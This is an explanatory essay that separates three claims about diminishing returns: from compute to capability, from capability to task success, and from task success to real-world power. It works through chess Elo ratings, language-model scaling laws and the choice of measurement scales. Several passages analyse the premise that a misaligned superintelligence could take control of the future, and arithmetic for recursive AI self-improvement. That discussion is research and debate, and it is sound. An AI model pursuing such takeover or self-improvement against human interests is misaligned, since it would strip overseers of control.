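# Diminishing returns to compute and diminishing returns to intelligence: how to tell the claims apart

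## The three claims and why they are confused

An activity has diminishing returns when each further unit of an input adds less output than the unit before it. A second sack of fertilizer, for example, adds less to a field's harvest than the first. The idea comes from economics, and people who argue about the limits of artificial intelligence often use it, but they don't always mean the same thing by it. Some mean that more computing power makes an AI system only slightly more capable. Others mean that a more capable system does only slightly better at its tasks, or that doing better at tasks brings only slightly more wealth, knowledge or influence. Any of these three claims could be true while the other two are false.

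The relationships form a chain. It begins with compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training or running an AI system. Compute helps to produce capability, meaning how able the system is on some stated scale, such as a rating or a benchmark score. Capability produces task success: the chance that the system completes a given task, or the share of a set of tasks that it completes. Task success in turn produces real-world power, the ability to bring about outcomes in the world, such as getting rich, advancing a science or beating a rival. Each link has its own claim:

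1. Each further unit of compute adds less capability.
2. Each further unit of capability adds less task success.
3. Each further unit of task success adds less real-world power.

Much of the confusion comes from the word "intelligence". In published arguments it usually means capability, but its meaning can shift to the compute behind a system or the influence the system would have. The argument is then about a different subject, though no explicit step marks the change.

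### A chess program with ten times the compute

Suppose a chess program gets ten times the compute. How much better does it play? Chess players measure strength with the Elo rating, a number for each player such that the gap between two players predicts the result of a game between them. Counting a win as one and a draw as one half, a player with a lead of $d$ points has an expected score of

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

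A lead of 200 points gives about 76%, close to the 75% of wins in *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012).

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, gathered records of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that ten times the compute was associated with 242 more rating points. The IBM team behind Deep Blue, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had planned on about 200. The way chess programs search explains numbers like these. A program looks ahead through possible moves and replies, and if each side has ten moves to consider, looking four half-moves ahead means examining 10,000 positions and looking five ahead means examining 100,000. Ten times the compute therefore lets a program look one half-move further, however far ahead it could already look.

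The 242 points are an average over very different programs, and the figure for a single program can differ. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* repeatedly halved the compute of one engine, Stockfish 8. The first halving lowered its rating by 14 points and the last by 335. Interpolating between those results gives a gain of roughly 840 points from a tenfold increase in compute at the bottom of the range, and only about 70 at the top.

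Better algorithms can also improve performance, even with less compute. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) compares Deep Blue, rated around 2,700 using 11.8 billion operations per second, with the later chess program Deep Rybka 3, rated 3,202 using 2.4 billion. Researchers account for such gains with "effective compute", which adjusts actual compute by how much more of it older methods would need to do as well.

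Whether the program wins is another matter, because that depends on who sits across the board. Take a program that starts at 2000 points and gains 242 with every tenfold increase. Let it play opponents who stay at 2000, first in single games and then in a seven-round knockout where the winner takes $100,000 and everyone else gets nothing. (For the knockout, count the expected score as the chance of surviving a round.)

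| Compute | Rating | Expected score in one game | Expected prize money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2000 | 50% | $800 |
| 10 | 2242 | 80% | $21,000 |
| 100 | 2484 | 94% | $66,000 |
| 1,000 | 2726 | 98.5% | $90,000 |
| 10,000 | 2968 | 99.6% | $97,000 |

The rating rises by the same amount in every row. The score gains 30 percentage points from the first tenfold increase and about one from the fourth, since nobody can score more than 100%. The prize money gains more than twice as much from the second tenfold increase as from the first, and the gains shrink after that. A single loss eliminates a player from a knockout, so going from 80% to 94% per game greatly improves the chance of winning seven games in a row.

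The result also depends on the opponent. Against the version of itself with a tenth of the compute, the program scores 80% in every row because, as Yudkowsky notes, a fixed rating gap means the same chance of winning at any level of play. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that in a game without draws, a strength rating can rise without limit even though the win rate against any given opponent cannot exceed 100%.

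The value of a win depends on things outside the game, so a curve of rating against compute cannot show it. Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov was a major event, but Fogelson and colleagues point out that any budget smartphone can now beat a world champion, so repeating the feat would impress no one. They also describe contests in which only rank counts, such as a government contract that goes to whichever model performs best. In such a contest, a slightly more capable model can win the entire reward.

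### Logarithms, power laws and saturation

"Diminishing returns" can describe several kinds of curve with very different consequences. A relationship is log-linear, or logarithmic, if multiplying the input by a fixed factor always adds the same amount of output. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* describes this in everyday terms, with each equal improvement taking another doubling of effort. In a power law, output is proportional to the input raised to a fixed exponent, so multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by a fixed factor. Economists call the exponent the elasticity. If it is 0.3, one percent more input yields about 0.3 percent more output. Saturation means that output approaches a ceiling it cannot pass, however much input is added.

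| Input | Log-linear | Power law, exponent 0.3 | Saturating at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 2 | 50 |
| 100 | 20 | 4 | 75 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 8 | 87.5 |
| 10,000 | 40 | 16 | 93.75 |

All three columns have diminishing returns, including the power law, whose output doubles at every row. Going from 1 to 10 takes nine extra units of input and adds one unit of output, or 0.11 for each. Going from 10 to 100 takes ninety and adds two, or 0.02 for each. (With an exponent above one, a power law would have increasing returns.)

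The difference between the first two columns matters in practice. Thompson and colleagues observe that economic theory typically assumes a power law between inputs and outputs, whereas in the fields they studied, exponential growth in compute brought only linear gains. A tenfold increase in compute was associated with a third of a degree less error in three-day weather forecasts and, at the oil company BP, a rise of 43 percentage points in the share of wells that succeeded. The log-linear fit for BP must eventually fail, even if it fits the data so far, because three such rises would take the success rate above 100%.

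People who follow AI training also use "diminishing returns" in another sense. According to *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, they mean that a model does worse than the known power laws predict. A model that performs exactly as predicted therefore shows no diminishing returns in this sense, even if its returns diminish steeply in the economist's sense.

### Shrinking gains with and without a ceiling

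A total can grow without limit even if the gains that add to it shrink toward zero. For example, two processes might both begin with a gain of 1. In one, the second unit of input adds 1/2, the third 1/3, the fourth 1/4, and so on, and the total eventually passes any number. In the other, each unit adds half as much as the one before it, and the total always stays below 2.

| Units of input | Total when unit *n* adds 1/*n* | Total when each gain is half the last |
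|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.93 | 1.998 |
| 100 | 5.19 | just under 2 |
| 1,000 | 7.49 | just under 2 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.39 | just under 2 |

The total in the middle column grows without limit. Units three and four together add more than a half. Units five to eight add at least 1/8 each, so they add at least another half, and so do the next eight units. Every doubling of the input adds at least a half, so the total grows like a logarithm. In the last column, the distance remaining to 2 always equals the gain just made, so the total gets closer and closer to 2 but never passes it.

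Even if a curve has no upper bound, further gains can be impractical. On the chess average above, ten more steps of 242 points would take ten billion times the compute. Knowing that a ceiling exists is also of little use without knowing where it is, since it might be just above the best human or far beyond. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) distinguishes the limits of intelligence itself from the limits of what a given stock of resources, a kind of hardware or a kind of algorithm can deliver, and notes that rapid self-improvement might stall at one of these lower limits. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says a plateau near human level is unlikely, at least for collectives of AI systems, but allows that diminishing returns or hard limits in effective compute might set the level that AI reaches.

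A flattening curve does not by itself show which case applies. Stockfish's ratings flatten toward the top of the tested range, but over a limited range this could mean either that they are approaching a ceiling or that they will keep rising without limit, but more slowly. The curve's shape also depends on the scale used to measure capability.

### What hangs on the difference

These distinctions matter for the argument that misaligned superintelligence could cause a catastrophe. A misaligned superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than any human, with goals that conflict with human interests. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk) lays out this argument before criticizing it. One premise is that a set of such systems would be capable of taking control of the future from humans. This premise concerns real-world power,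 and diminishing returns anywhere along the chain can look like a reason to doubt it.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) offers reassurance of this kind. It observes that intelligence does not simply scale with computing power and that further reasoning ability has diminishing returns in real-world domains. It concludes that computation alone is unlikely to confer the near-omniscient power that extinction scenarios assume. The first observation concerns how compute affects capability. The second concerns what capability achieves, and it needs separate evidence because scaling curves don't measure this. On the alarming side, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) opens a policy briefing with the point that there is no ceiling at human-level capabilities. That may well be right, but it doesn't by itself establish how far past the human level a system would get or what it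 could do from there.

The slide from one claim to another is easiest to see when an argument starts from a logarithm. *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* concludes from that relationship that an IQ of 3000 is highly implausible, possibly beyond what a civilization using the whole output of its star could achieve. A reader then asked for the author's estimate of the returns to intelligence. The question was fair, because how hard a system is to improve doesn't determine how much it gains from improving. In *Three Observations*, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asserts that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources behind it, but that the social and economic value of linear gains in intelligence is "super-exponential". If he is right, returns diminish from resources to intelligence but increase from intelligence to value.

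A limit on capability need not limit its effects either. The AI researcher François Chollet conjectures that intelligence is like a ball that can be made rounder only until it is nearly a perfect sphere. On the blog Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith writes that he thinks this could be true but that AI could still deliver huge productivity gains, partly because building more data centers makes it possible to run more copies of an AI at once, which isn't possible with people.

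### Early attempts to separate the questions

In a 2013 paper, Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI, framed the problem as one of returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning what an AI gains when it uses its abilities to improve itself. One position in the paper, the "intelligence fizzle", starts from the observation that most tasks in computer science require exponentially more computing power for linear gains in performance. In the accompanying scenario, millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann accomplish only logarithmically more than one, and such AIs are not worth the cost of building. This position applies a single curve to the whole chain from compute to economic value.

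Yudkowsky counters this with cases that don't follow a single pattern. Chess ratings rise linearly as compute rises exponentially. But humans have roughly four times the cortex of a chimpanzee and seem, in many important senses, to get more than four times the real-world return. He concludes that nobody should expect one law to cover all the cases, since they are all true and describe different relationships.

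The LessWrong author DragonGod later listed three open questions. One is what marginal returns in cognitive capability come from computational resources such as training compute, data and memory. Another is how much real-world capability comes from extra cognitive capability. DragonGod proposed measuring this in money and used the pricing of insurance as an example. The third is how much more capable each generation of AI would be if the previous generation designed it. The question about computational resources matches the first link of the chain, and the question about real-world capability covers the other two, task success and power. The third question is about reinvestment, a loop in which capability feeds back into algorithms and compute. The loop depends on the links but is not one of them.

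DragonGod wanted each question answered separately for different ranges of ability, from below human level to far above it, and gave a reason in a later forum question, *Why do people think intelligence will be easy*. When predictive accuracy rises from 50% to 75% to 87.5%, each gain is half the previous one. At lower accuracy, the gains double as it rises from 6.25% to 12.5% to 25% to 50%. DragonGod counts all these steps as equal improvements in prediction, so returns that shrink at the top of a curve may have grown lower down.

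## Restating an argument and choosing a scale for capability

In DragonGod's example, the gains shrink or grow depending on what counts as an equal step of improvement. Anyone judging an argument about returns therefore needs to know which quantities each premise connects and what scale is used to measure them. Both can be checked with pencil and paper. It makes sense to check the quantities first, because a mismatch there can invalidate the argument whatever scales it uses.

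### Rewriting premises as inputs and outputs

One way to check whether an argument's premises connect is to rewrite each in the form "ten times more of X gives this much more of Y" and see whether the Y of each premise is the X of the next. If it makes no sense to multiply X, as with a chess rating, the premise can use a fixed increase instead, such as "200 points more of X". The premises in the chess example do connect compute with money. Ten times the compute gives 242 more rating points, those points raise the expected score against a 2000-rated opponent from 50% to 80%, and that rise increases the expected prize from $800 to $21,000.

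The premises of an argument in ordinary prose rarely fit together this well, because the same word can mean one thing as the output of one premise and another as the input of the next. Three words often cause this problem.

| Word | As the output of one premise | As the input of the next |
|---|---|---|
| performance | accuracy at predicting text, or a test score | success at useful work |
| intelligence | a position on a curve of scores against compute | the ability to do research, persuade people or win a conflict |
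| returns | capability gained from more compute | money, discoveries or influence gained from more capability |

"Returns" is the hardest to catch because writers often leave out either the input or the output. In economics, "returns to labor" means what extra labor brings in, so the word after "to" names the input. A curve of capability against compute therefore shows returns to compute. To show returns to intelligence, a curve would need intelligence on the horizontal axis.

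### From scaling laws to explosive self-improvement

People in machine learning have discussed an argument that makes good practice because its first step is well supported. It starts from scaling laws, which describe how a language model's prediction error falls as its builders add training data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). The error follows a power law and falls slowly, so doubling the parameters or the data does not double the model's performance. The next step is to call this "diminishing returns to intelligence". The last step is to treat these returns as crucial for forecasting AI risk, since whether AI could improve itself explosively depends heavily on how much extra intelligence helps at around the human level.

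Restated, the argument has two premises:

1. Ten times more parameters and data give a fixed percentage less prediction error.
2. This much more intelligence gives this much more ability to build a better AI.

In the claim about diminishing returns to compute, the output is prediction error, while in the claim about diminishing returns to intelligence, the input is intelligence. Inferring the second from the first requires a premise about how much a given reduction in prediction error increases success at AI research, which a scaling law does not provide.

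A made-up example shows how much depends on the gap. Suppose that ten times the effective compute makes an AI 1.5 times as productive at AI research, that the relationship is a power law, and that any rise in research productivity soon raises effective compute by the same factor. A tenfold increase in effective compute then leads to a 1.5-fold increase, followed by a 7% increase, and the process slows to a halt. If ten times the effective compute instead makes the AI 20 times as productive, the tenfold increase leads to a 20-fold increase, followed by a 49-fold increase, and the process accelerates. The scaling law for prediction error could be identical in both cases.

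Restating the first premise also helps avoid mistaking the power law for a log-linear curve. With an exponent of 0.1, three tenfold increases in compute reduce an error of 100 to 79, then 63, then 50. Each increase cuts the error by the same 21%, but the absolute drop shrinks from 21 to 16 to 13.

Differences between people offer some evidence about the missing premise. Human brains differ in volume by less than a factor of two, so if brains followed scaling laws like those of language models, these differences should hardly matter. Yet people differ enormously in what they achieve intellectually. One explanation is that, near the human level, a small fall in prediction error makes many more tasks solvable, perhaps so many that the number of solvable tasks grows in proportion to the number of parameters. Another is that the differences only look large, because people compare themselves on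 tasks that some can do and others can't, and ignore the tasks that everyone or no one can do. A third is that brains differ in ways unrelated to size. Harmful mutations might add noise to neural signals, or people might differ in the biological equivalent of a learning rate, the setting that controls how much each example changes a model. Because nobody has settled which explanation is right, the human evidence can't supply the missing premise, but it does make it risky to assume that a slow fall in error means a slow rise in ability.

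Critics replied that an AI could cause an upheaval by being faster than people, even if it wasn't smarter. An AI of merely human ability that worked a thousand times as fast as a person might produce a thousand years of research in one year, at least in theoretical fields. (A factor of about 5.6 would come just from never resting, if a person manages 30 hours of intensive work a week.) The counter-reply was that one such system would match a thousand researchers, whereas a thousand years of science takes a whole civilization, so it would also take a large population of copies. Copies have an advantage over people because engineers can probably easily give all the others whatever one copy works out, while people have to be taught one by one.

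The main answer to both points is that experiments would become the bottleneck. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2022) gives the arithmetic for any process with a part that nobody can speed up. If that part is a tenth of the work, the whole process can go at most ten times faster. Speeding up the other nine-tenths a thousandfold would make the whole process 9.9 times faster.

These replies concern different inputs. "Ten times more thinking speed gives this much more research" and "ten times more copies give this much more research" are separate premises, and either could be true even if extra intelligence added nothing. The replies are compatible with the scaling law, but if they are right, it doesn't determine how explosive progress could be. The point about experiments applies to speed, copies and intelligence alike, though a smarter researcher might also need fewer experiments.

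The same switch occurs in arguments for an intelligence explosion. According to Thorstad, the philosopher David Chalmers makes a claim about what intelligence brings, but his supporting example, the gap between Alan Turing and an average person, concerns skill at designing machines.

### Ord's problem with measuring intelligence

Even if every output matches the next input, a claim of diminishing returns still needs a scale, because it compares the sizes of gains. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, argues that choosing this scale is a neglected problem in AI research. People famously disagree about what intelligence is. But even if everyone agreed on how to rank all AI systems from least to most intelligent, there would still be no agreed way to assign numbers to them. The same progress could show increasing returns under one assignment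 and diminishing returns under another, even if both preserved the ranking.

Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, applies measurement theory's standard types of scale to AI. Each type is defined by which changes to the numbers preserve their meaning. A leaderboard ranking is an ordinal scale, so any change that keeps the order preserves the meaning. On an interval scale, equal gaps mean the same thing everywhere, but the zero is arbitrary. With calendar years, for example, 1900 to 1950 is as long as 1950 to 2000, but the year 2000 is not twice the year 1000. A ratio scale has a true zero, so "twice as much" makes sense. Perrier's examples are training time, energy use and parameter count.

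"Each tenfold increase in compute adds less capability than the last" compares differences in capability, so it requires at least an interval scale. "Twice as capable" requires a ratio scale, which has a true zero. Thorstad distinguishes relative growth, where going from 1 to 2 is the same rate as going from 2 to 4, from absolute growth, where it is the same as going from 2 to 3. People usually measure relative growth, and only that kind requires a true zero. Forecasting machines "orders of magnitude" more intelligent than people requires one too, but forecasters usually don't say where it lies. Transistor counts on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and Thorstad asks anyone who would call computers 33 million times more intelligent to explain what notion of intelligence makes that meaningful.

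### Chess ratings as logarithms

Chess is Ord's clearest case because the mathematics is exact. Elo ratings come from a statistical model named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, which gives each player $i$ a positive strength $\pi_i$ and sets the chance that $i$ beats $j$ at

$$p_{ij} = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}$$

The chance that $j$ beats $i$ has the same denominator, with $\pi_j$ on top. Dividing one by the other gives the odds:

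$$\frac{p_{ij}}{p_{ji}} = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_j}$$

A player who doubles in strength therefore doubles the odds of winning against every opponent. Multiplying everyone's strength by the same number leaves these odds unchanged, so we can choose the unit. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) points out that if the average player (by geometric mean) has strength 1, a player's strength is the odds of beating that average player.

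Chess ratings are a transformation of these strengths. Edwards (2025), in *Drawn Games and Tied Pools*, gives it as $r_i = r_0 + 400\log_{10}\pi_i$, where $r_0$ is an arbitrary constant. Subtracting one player's rating from another's removes the constant:

$$r_i - r_j = 400\log_{10}\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_j} = 400\log_{10}\frac{p_{ij}}{p_{ji}}$$

The rating gap is thus 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the odds. A gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and a gap of 800 means 100 to 1. AI researchers use the same convention. *ArtifactArena* (2026) uses it to rate AI models by contests between the things they build. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) applies it to language models and notes that only differences between ratings are meaningful.

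A steady rise in Elo is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Thompson and colleagues found that chess programs gained 37.6 points a year on average, and they describe progress of this kind as linear. At that rate, the odds grow by 24% a year and double about every 3.2 years. They also report a gain of 242 points from ten times the compute, which multiplies the odds by 4.

That makes the odds a power law in compute with an exponent of about 0.6, so returns still diminish. On another reasonable scale, returns increase. If the program plays two games against the 2000-rated opponent, the probability that it wins both divided by the probability that it loses both is the square of its odds in one game. This ratio therefore has an exponent of about 1.2.

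| Compute | Elo rating | Odds of winning one game | Odds of winning both games rather than losing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2000 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2242 | 4 | 16 |
| 100 | 2484 | 16 | 263 |
| 1,000 | 2726 | 65 | 4,270 |
| 10,000 | 2968 | 263 | 69,200 |

Every column describes the same program and the same opponent. The gains per unit of compute fall fast in the second column, fall more slowly in the third, and rise in the fourth.

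The spacing of the ratings also depends on the choice of statistical model. When Arpad Elo devised the system in the late 1950s, he assumed that players' performances follow a normal distribution. According to *Rating of players by Laplace approximation and dynamic modeling* (2023), modern versions mostly use the Bradley-Terry model instead. If the two models are set to agree on the result of a 200-point gap, then at an 800-point gap the weaker player wins about one game in 100 under Bradley-Terry and about one in 420 under the normal distribution.

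How to count draws is a further choice. Edwards considers two players whose match ends 48 to 24. If there were no draws, the winner is twice as strong as the loser, a gap of 120 points. If the same score came from 32 wins, 8 losses and 32 draws, the winner is four times as strong under a widely used method, a gap of 241 points. The two estimates differ by half the gain from a tenfold increase in compute. Edwards considers this a flaw in the method and prefers to count each draw as half a win.

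Some results in Thompson and colleagues' study depend less on the choice of scale than the chess ratings do. At BP, more compute raised the share of successful wells, and rescaling "drilling skill" wouldn't change the number of dry wells. An onshore well cost an estimated $4.9 million to $8.3 million to drill, so a rise of 43 percentage points would mean 43 fewer failures per 100 wells, worth roughly $210 million to $360 million.

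### A measure that reaches infinity

Ord's other case involves two measures of reliability, the percentage of tasks that a system gets right and the mean time between failures, which is a standard measure in engineering. If each task takes an hour and failures are random, a system that gets a share $p$ of its tasks right fails once every $1/(1-p)$ hours on average. Suppose that $p$ starts at 90% and rises by one percentage point a year.

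| Year | Tasks right | Mean time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 hours |
| 5 | 95% | 20 hours |
| 9 | 99% | 100 hours |
| 9.9 | 99.9% | 1,000 hours |
| 10 | 100% | infinite |

In the middle column, progress is steady and ends at a ceiling. In the last column, it accelerates until it reaches infinity on a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Both columns describe the same event: a system has stopped making mistakes on one kind of task. Few real systems become perfectly reliable, but it would not be paradoxical if one did.

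Ord compares an infinite time between failures to the infinity at the edge of a black hole in Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description. Physicists took decades to establish that this infinity, unlike the one at the center, came from the choice of coordinates. An infinite time between failures likewise comes from the choice of scale. Ord applies the same caution to METR's time horizon, a widely used measure of the length of task an AI system can complete, because it behaves somewhat like a time between failures. A system with an infinite horizon on those tasks could still be bad at learning from few examples, or have little creativity.

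### What survives a change of scale

Some statements about capability remain true when one measure is replaced with another that keeps all systems in the same order. For example, if a program passed the world champion's level on the old measure, it passes that level on the new one with the same amount of compute, because the champion's score and the program's score change together.

| Statement | Any change that keeps the order | Multiplying and adding constants | Changing only the unit |
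|---|---|---|---|
| System B is more capable than system A | survives | survives | survives |
| Beating the champion takes this much compute | survives | survives | survives |
| System B has reached a named threshold | survives | survives | survives |
| The second tenfold increase in compute added less capability than the first | fails | survives | survives |
| System B is twice as capable as system A | fails | fails | survives |

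It helps to restate claims about curvature as claims about how much compute specific results take. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that a modern chess algorithm could have played at Kasparov's level on a single ordinary computer from 1994, years before Deep Blue reached that level with far more compute. This comparison describes progress in algorithms without using a rating scale. Similarly, someone who thinks that AI has hit diminishing returns can say how much more compute the next result will take than the last one did.

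Perrier notes that one system may be better than another at some tasks and worse at others, in which case the two have no single rank order. "More capable" then has a clear meaning only for a specified set of tasks.

A prediction of a true singularity depends less on the choice of scale than claims about curvature do. If a quantity rises to infinity by a certain date, its logarithm does too, so Ord finds that the prediction holds on either scale. A claim of "faster than exponential" growth is more dependent on scale, because a quantity that grows as the exponential of an exponential has a logarithm that grows only exponentially. Even the date of a singularity means little if the other measure has a ceiling, as the percentage of tasks done correctly does.

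### Are some scales more natural than others?

*Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* accepts that any order-preserving measure of capability is formally valid but calls the logarithm of effective compute the most natural one. On that scale, the success rate on a typical test follows a symmetrical S-curve. Most of these curves have similar widths, with models going from low to near-perfect scores over about one order of magnitude of effective compute (the range is 0.5 to 2). If plotted against compute itself, the curves would be lopsided, and those for harder tests would be much wider.

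Human IQ tests provide a second argument. Older tests grade people on a bell curve. Newer ones estimate ability from the difficulty of the questions a person gets right, using an S-curve for each question that relates ability to the chance of a correct answer. The two methods agree closely between about IQ 70 and 145, which is decent evidence that IQ isn't an arbitrary numbering within that range. The relationship between IQ and compute is much less certain. The essay's best estimate is 25 to 100 IQ points for each tenfold increase in compute, and there are no good data above 145 even for people.

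A commenter objected that test designers' choices shape the curves. Nobody publishes a test that current models already ace, and designers make tests hard enough that models won't ace them too soon, so the curves might look much the same however fast AI was improving. The author answered that the logarithmic scale gives the simplest description of the data, which is true and a good reason to draw the graph that way.

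If someone defines intelligence as the logarithm of effective compute, then "intelligence grows only with the logarithm of compute" is true by definition, and no experiment could refute it.

The same S-curves also look quite different in odds. A symmetrical S-curve against the logarithm of compute $C$ is the same thing as

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{C}{C_0}\right)^{k}$$

where $p$ is the success rate and $C_0$ is the compute at which it reaches 50%. Going from 10% to 90% takes the odds from 1/9 to 9, an 81-fold rise. If that takes ten times the effective compute, $k$ is about 1.9, and the odds of success have increasing returns. On a test that takes a hundredfold increase, $k$ is just under 1. The data that make a logarithmic scale look natural are therefore also data in which returns to compute often increase.

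The right scale for capability depends on what it is used for in the argument's next premise. A factory that has to run unattended for a month needs a long time between failures, so its owner gains a lot when accuracy rises from 99% to 99.9% and failures become a tenth as frequent. A shop that loses ten dollars on each wrong order cares about the percentage, and the same improvement saves it nine cents an order. Each owner has a good reason to call a different scale natural, and they would draw opposite curves of the same system's progress.

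An argument has to use the same scale for capability in every premise. If chess capability is measured in Elo, it grows with the logarithm of compute, and the odds of winning grow exponentially with capability. On the Bradley-Terry scale, capability is a power law in compute, and the odds are proportional to capability. On either scale, successive tenfold increases in compute take the odds from 1 to 4, 16, 65 and 263. Combining the logarithm from the first scale with the proportionality from the second wrongly gives 1, 4, 7, 10 and 13.

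## Testing the claim about compute and capability

Most of the evidence on how capability responds to compute comes from language models, and much of it uses a measure called loss. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it assigned to the token that came next. A loss of 1 means that the correct token typically got a probability of about 37%, a loss of 0.8 means about 45%, and a loss of 0 would mean perfect prediction.

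### What scaling laws measure

Developers make a language model in stages. Pretraining teaches it to predict a huge body of text. Later stages, above all reinforcement learning, reward it for solving problems, writing code and behaving as its developers intend. The classical scaling laws describe only pretraining. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, gives the usual starting point:

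$$L(N,D) = E + AN^{-\alpha} + BD^{-\beta}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is a floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is never fully predictable. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to results. Training takes roughly $6ND$ calculations, so a developer with a fixed budget has to trade a larger model against more data. With the best trade, loss depends on compute $C$ alone:

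$$L(C) \approx E + KC^{-\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta}$$

The exponent $\kappa$ is smaller than either $\alpha$ or $\beta$ because ten times the compute isn't enough to train a model with ten times the parameters on ten times the data.

Lu calls this a ratio law. It relates a change in compute to a change in loss, but doesn't specify what abilities a given amount of compute will produce. It also leaves out the cost of the compute in chips, electricity and engineering, and what a model learns after pretraining. Reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable, but pretraining loss doesn't depend on it, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

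### Half the loss for a million times the compute

The charts in the 2020 OpenAI paper that made scaling laws famous, by Jared Kaplan and others, show loss falling in straight lines as compute, data and parameters grow. As Toby Ord points out in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), both axes are logarithmic, and on the compute chart the loss falls from 6 to 3 while compute rises a millionfold.

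The exponent in that chart is about 0.05. Ord defines accuracy as one divided by the loss, so accuracy grows as the twentieth root of compute, and doubling it takes $2^{20}$ times the compute, or about a million. The same paper's exponents imply that doubling accuracy takes $2^{13}$ times the parameters if only parameters limit the model, and $2^{11}$ times the data if only data do. Multiplying those two gives $2^{24}$ times the compute, or about 17 million. The two estimates differ by a factor of 16, but either way, doubling accuracy takes vastly more compute.

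These exponents describe older models, and the 2020 power law has no floor. Ord notes that the best-known later study, DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" paper, has a curve that bends away from a straight line, so improvement takes even more compute than a power law would imply. A floor would produce this kind of bend.

Ord also points to the steps between OpenAI's models. GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. With an exponent of 0.05, a 70-fold increase in compute lowers the loss by only 19%. Yet people noticed each improvement immediately. According to OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples, and GPT-4 could make good use of step-by-step reasoning.

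### Power laws in loss and straight lines in test scores

Ord also cites a pair of charts that OpenAI published in 2024 with o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. They plot o1's score on AIME, a mathematics contest for strong high school students, against the compute used for training in one chart and for answering in the other. Both charts show a roughly straight line, and only the compute axis is logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of percentage points to the score.

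People often treat this as the same finding as the power law in loss, but it's a different relationship on a different measure. Here is how the two might look for one series of models, with an exponent of 0.05 for the loss and an invented test on which each tenfold increase adds 20 points:

| Compute | Loss | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 20% |
| 10 | 1.78 | 40% |
| 100 | 1.59 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 1.42 | 80% |
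| 10,000 | 1.26 | 100% |
| 100,000 | 1.12 | no higher score exists |

The power law could in principle continue, but the test score, like BP's success rate, can't exceed 100%. Working out the scores from the loss column also requires knowledge of the test.

Ord uses computer science to explain why the difference between exponential and power-law scaling matters. If equal gains need exponentially more resources, as with the o1 scores, computer scientists usually call the approach intractable, and it resembles trying every possible answer in turn. Under a power law, the resources needed grow only polynomially, which normally counts as tractable. But the powers in computer science are usually 2 or 3, and Ord doubts that anyone would call a twentieth power tractable.

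The dispute on LessWrong in 2026 over whether intelligence is logarithmic in compute and data turns on this distinction. For data as for compute, what researchers measured in 2020 was a power law in loss. It becomes a logarithm if capability means the logarithm of Ord's accuracy, because taking logarithms of both sides of $a \propto C^{0.05}$ gives

$$\ln a = 0.05 \ln C + \text{constant}$$

Both descriptions are then correct, and the data can't be used to choose between them. *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*, the essay that began the exchange, relied instead on test scores, which follow S-curves that look straight in the middle. The objection that test designers' choices shape those curves also applies to the straight stretches.

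### Poor returns per unit and fast progress per year

At an exponent of 0.05, halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. Models still improved quickly because developers kept multiplying the compute and finding ways to need less of it. Ord cites estimates from Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, that training compute grew about fourfold a year while better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year. Effective compute therefore grew about twelvefold a year, or about 1,700-fold in three years. At the same exponent, that increase lowers the loss by 31%.

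Ord does not count algorithmic advances as better scaling, because an improvement that took 70 times the compute before an advance still takes 70 times the compute afterwards, only from a lower starting point. This is right about any single advance, but the gains from repeated advances multiply, and continued improvement under a power law requires multiplying compute repeatedly. Lu calculates the effect for a developer whose yearly budget of physical resources never grows. Without efficiency gains, ten more years at the same rate bring total compute to 11 times the first year's amount, and with an exponent of 0.063 the part of the loss above the floor falls by 14%. If efficiency doubles every 16 months, total compute reaches about 350 times the first year's amount, and the same part of the loss falls by 31%.

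The current pace of algorithmic progress is very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold each year, perhaps tenfold or more. This estimate includes gains from better data as well as better algorithms, and relaxing some assumptions could move some estimates by nearly another factor of ten. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* gives a much higher figure, but for the compute that later models need to match earlier ones. One critic replied that the method gives individual results from 1.154 to more than 10 quadrillion, and that catching up with Grok or Llama differs from catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

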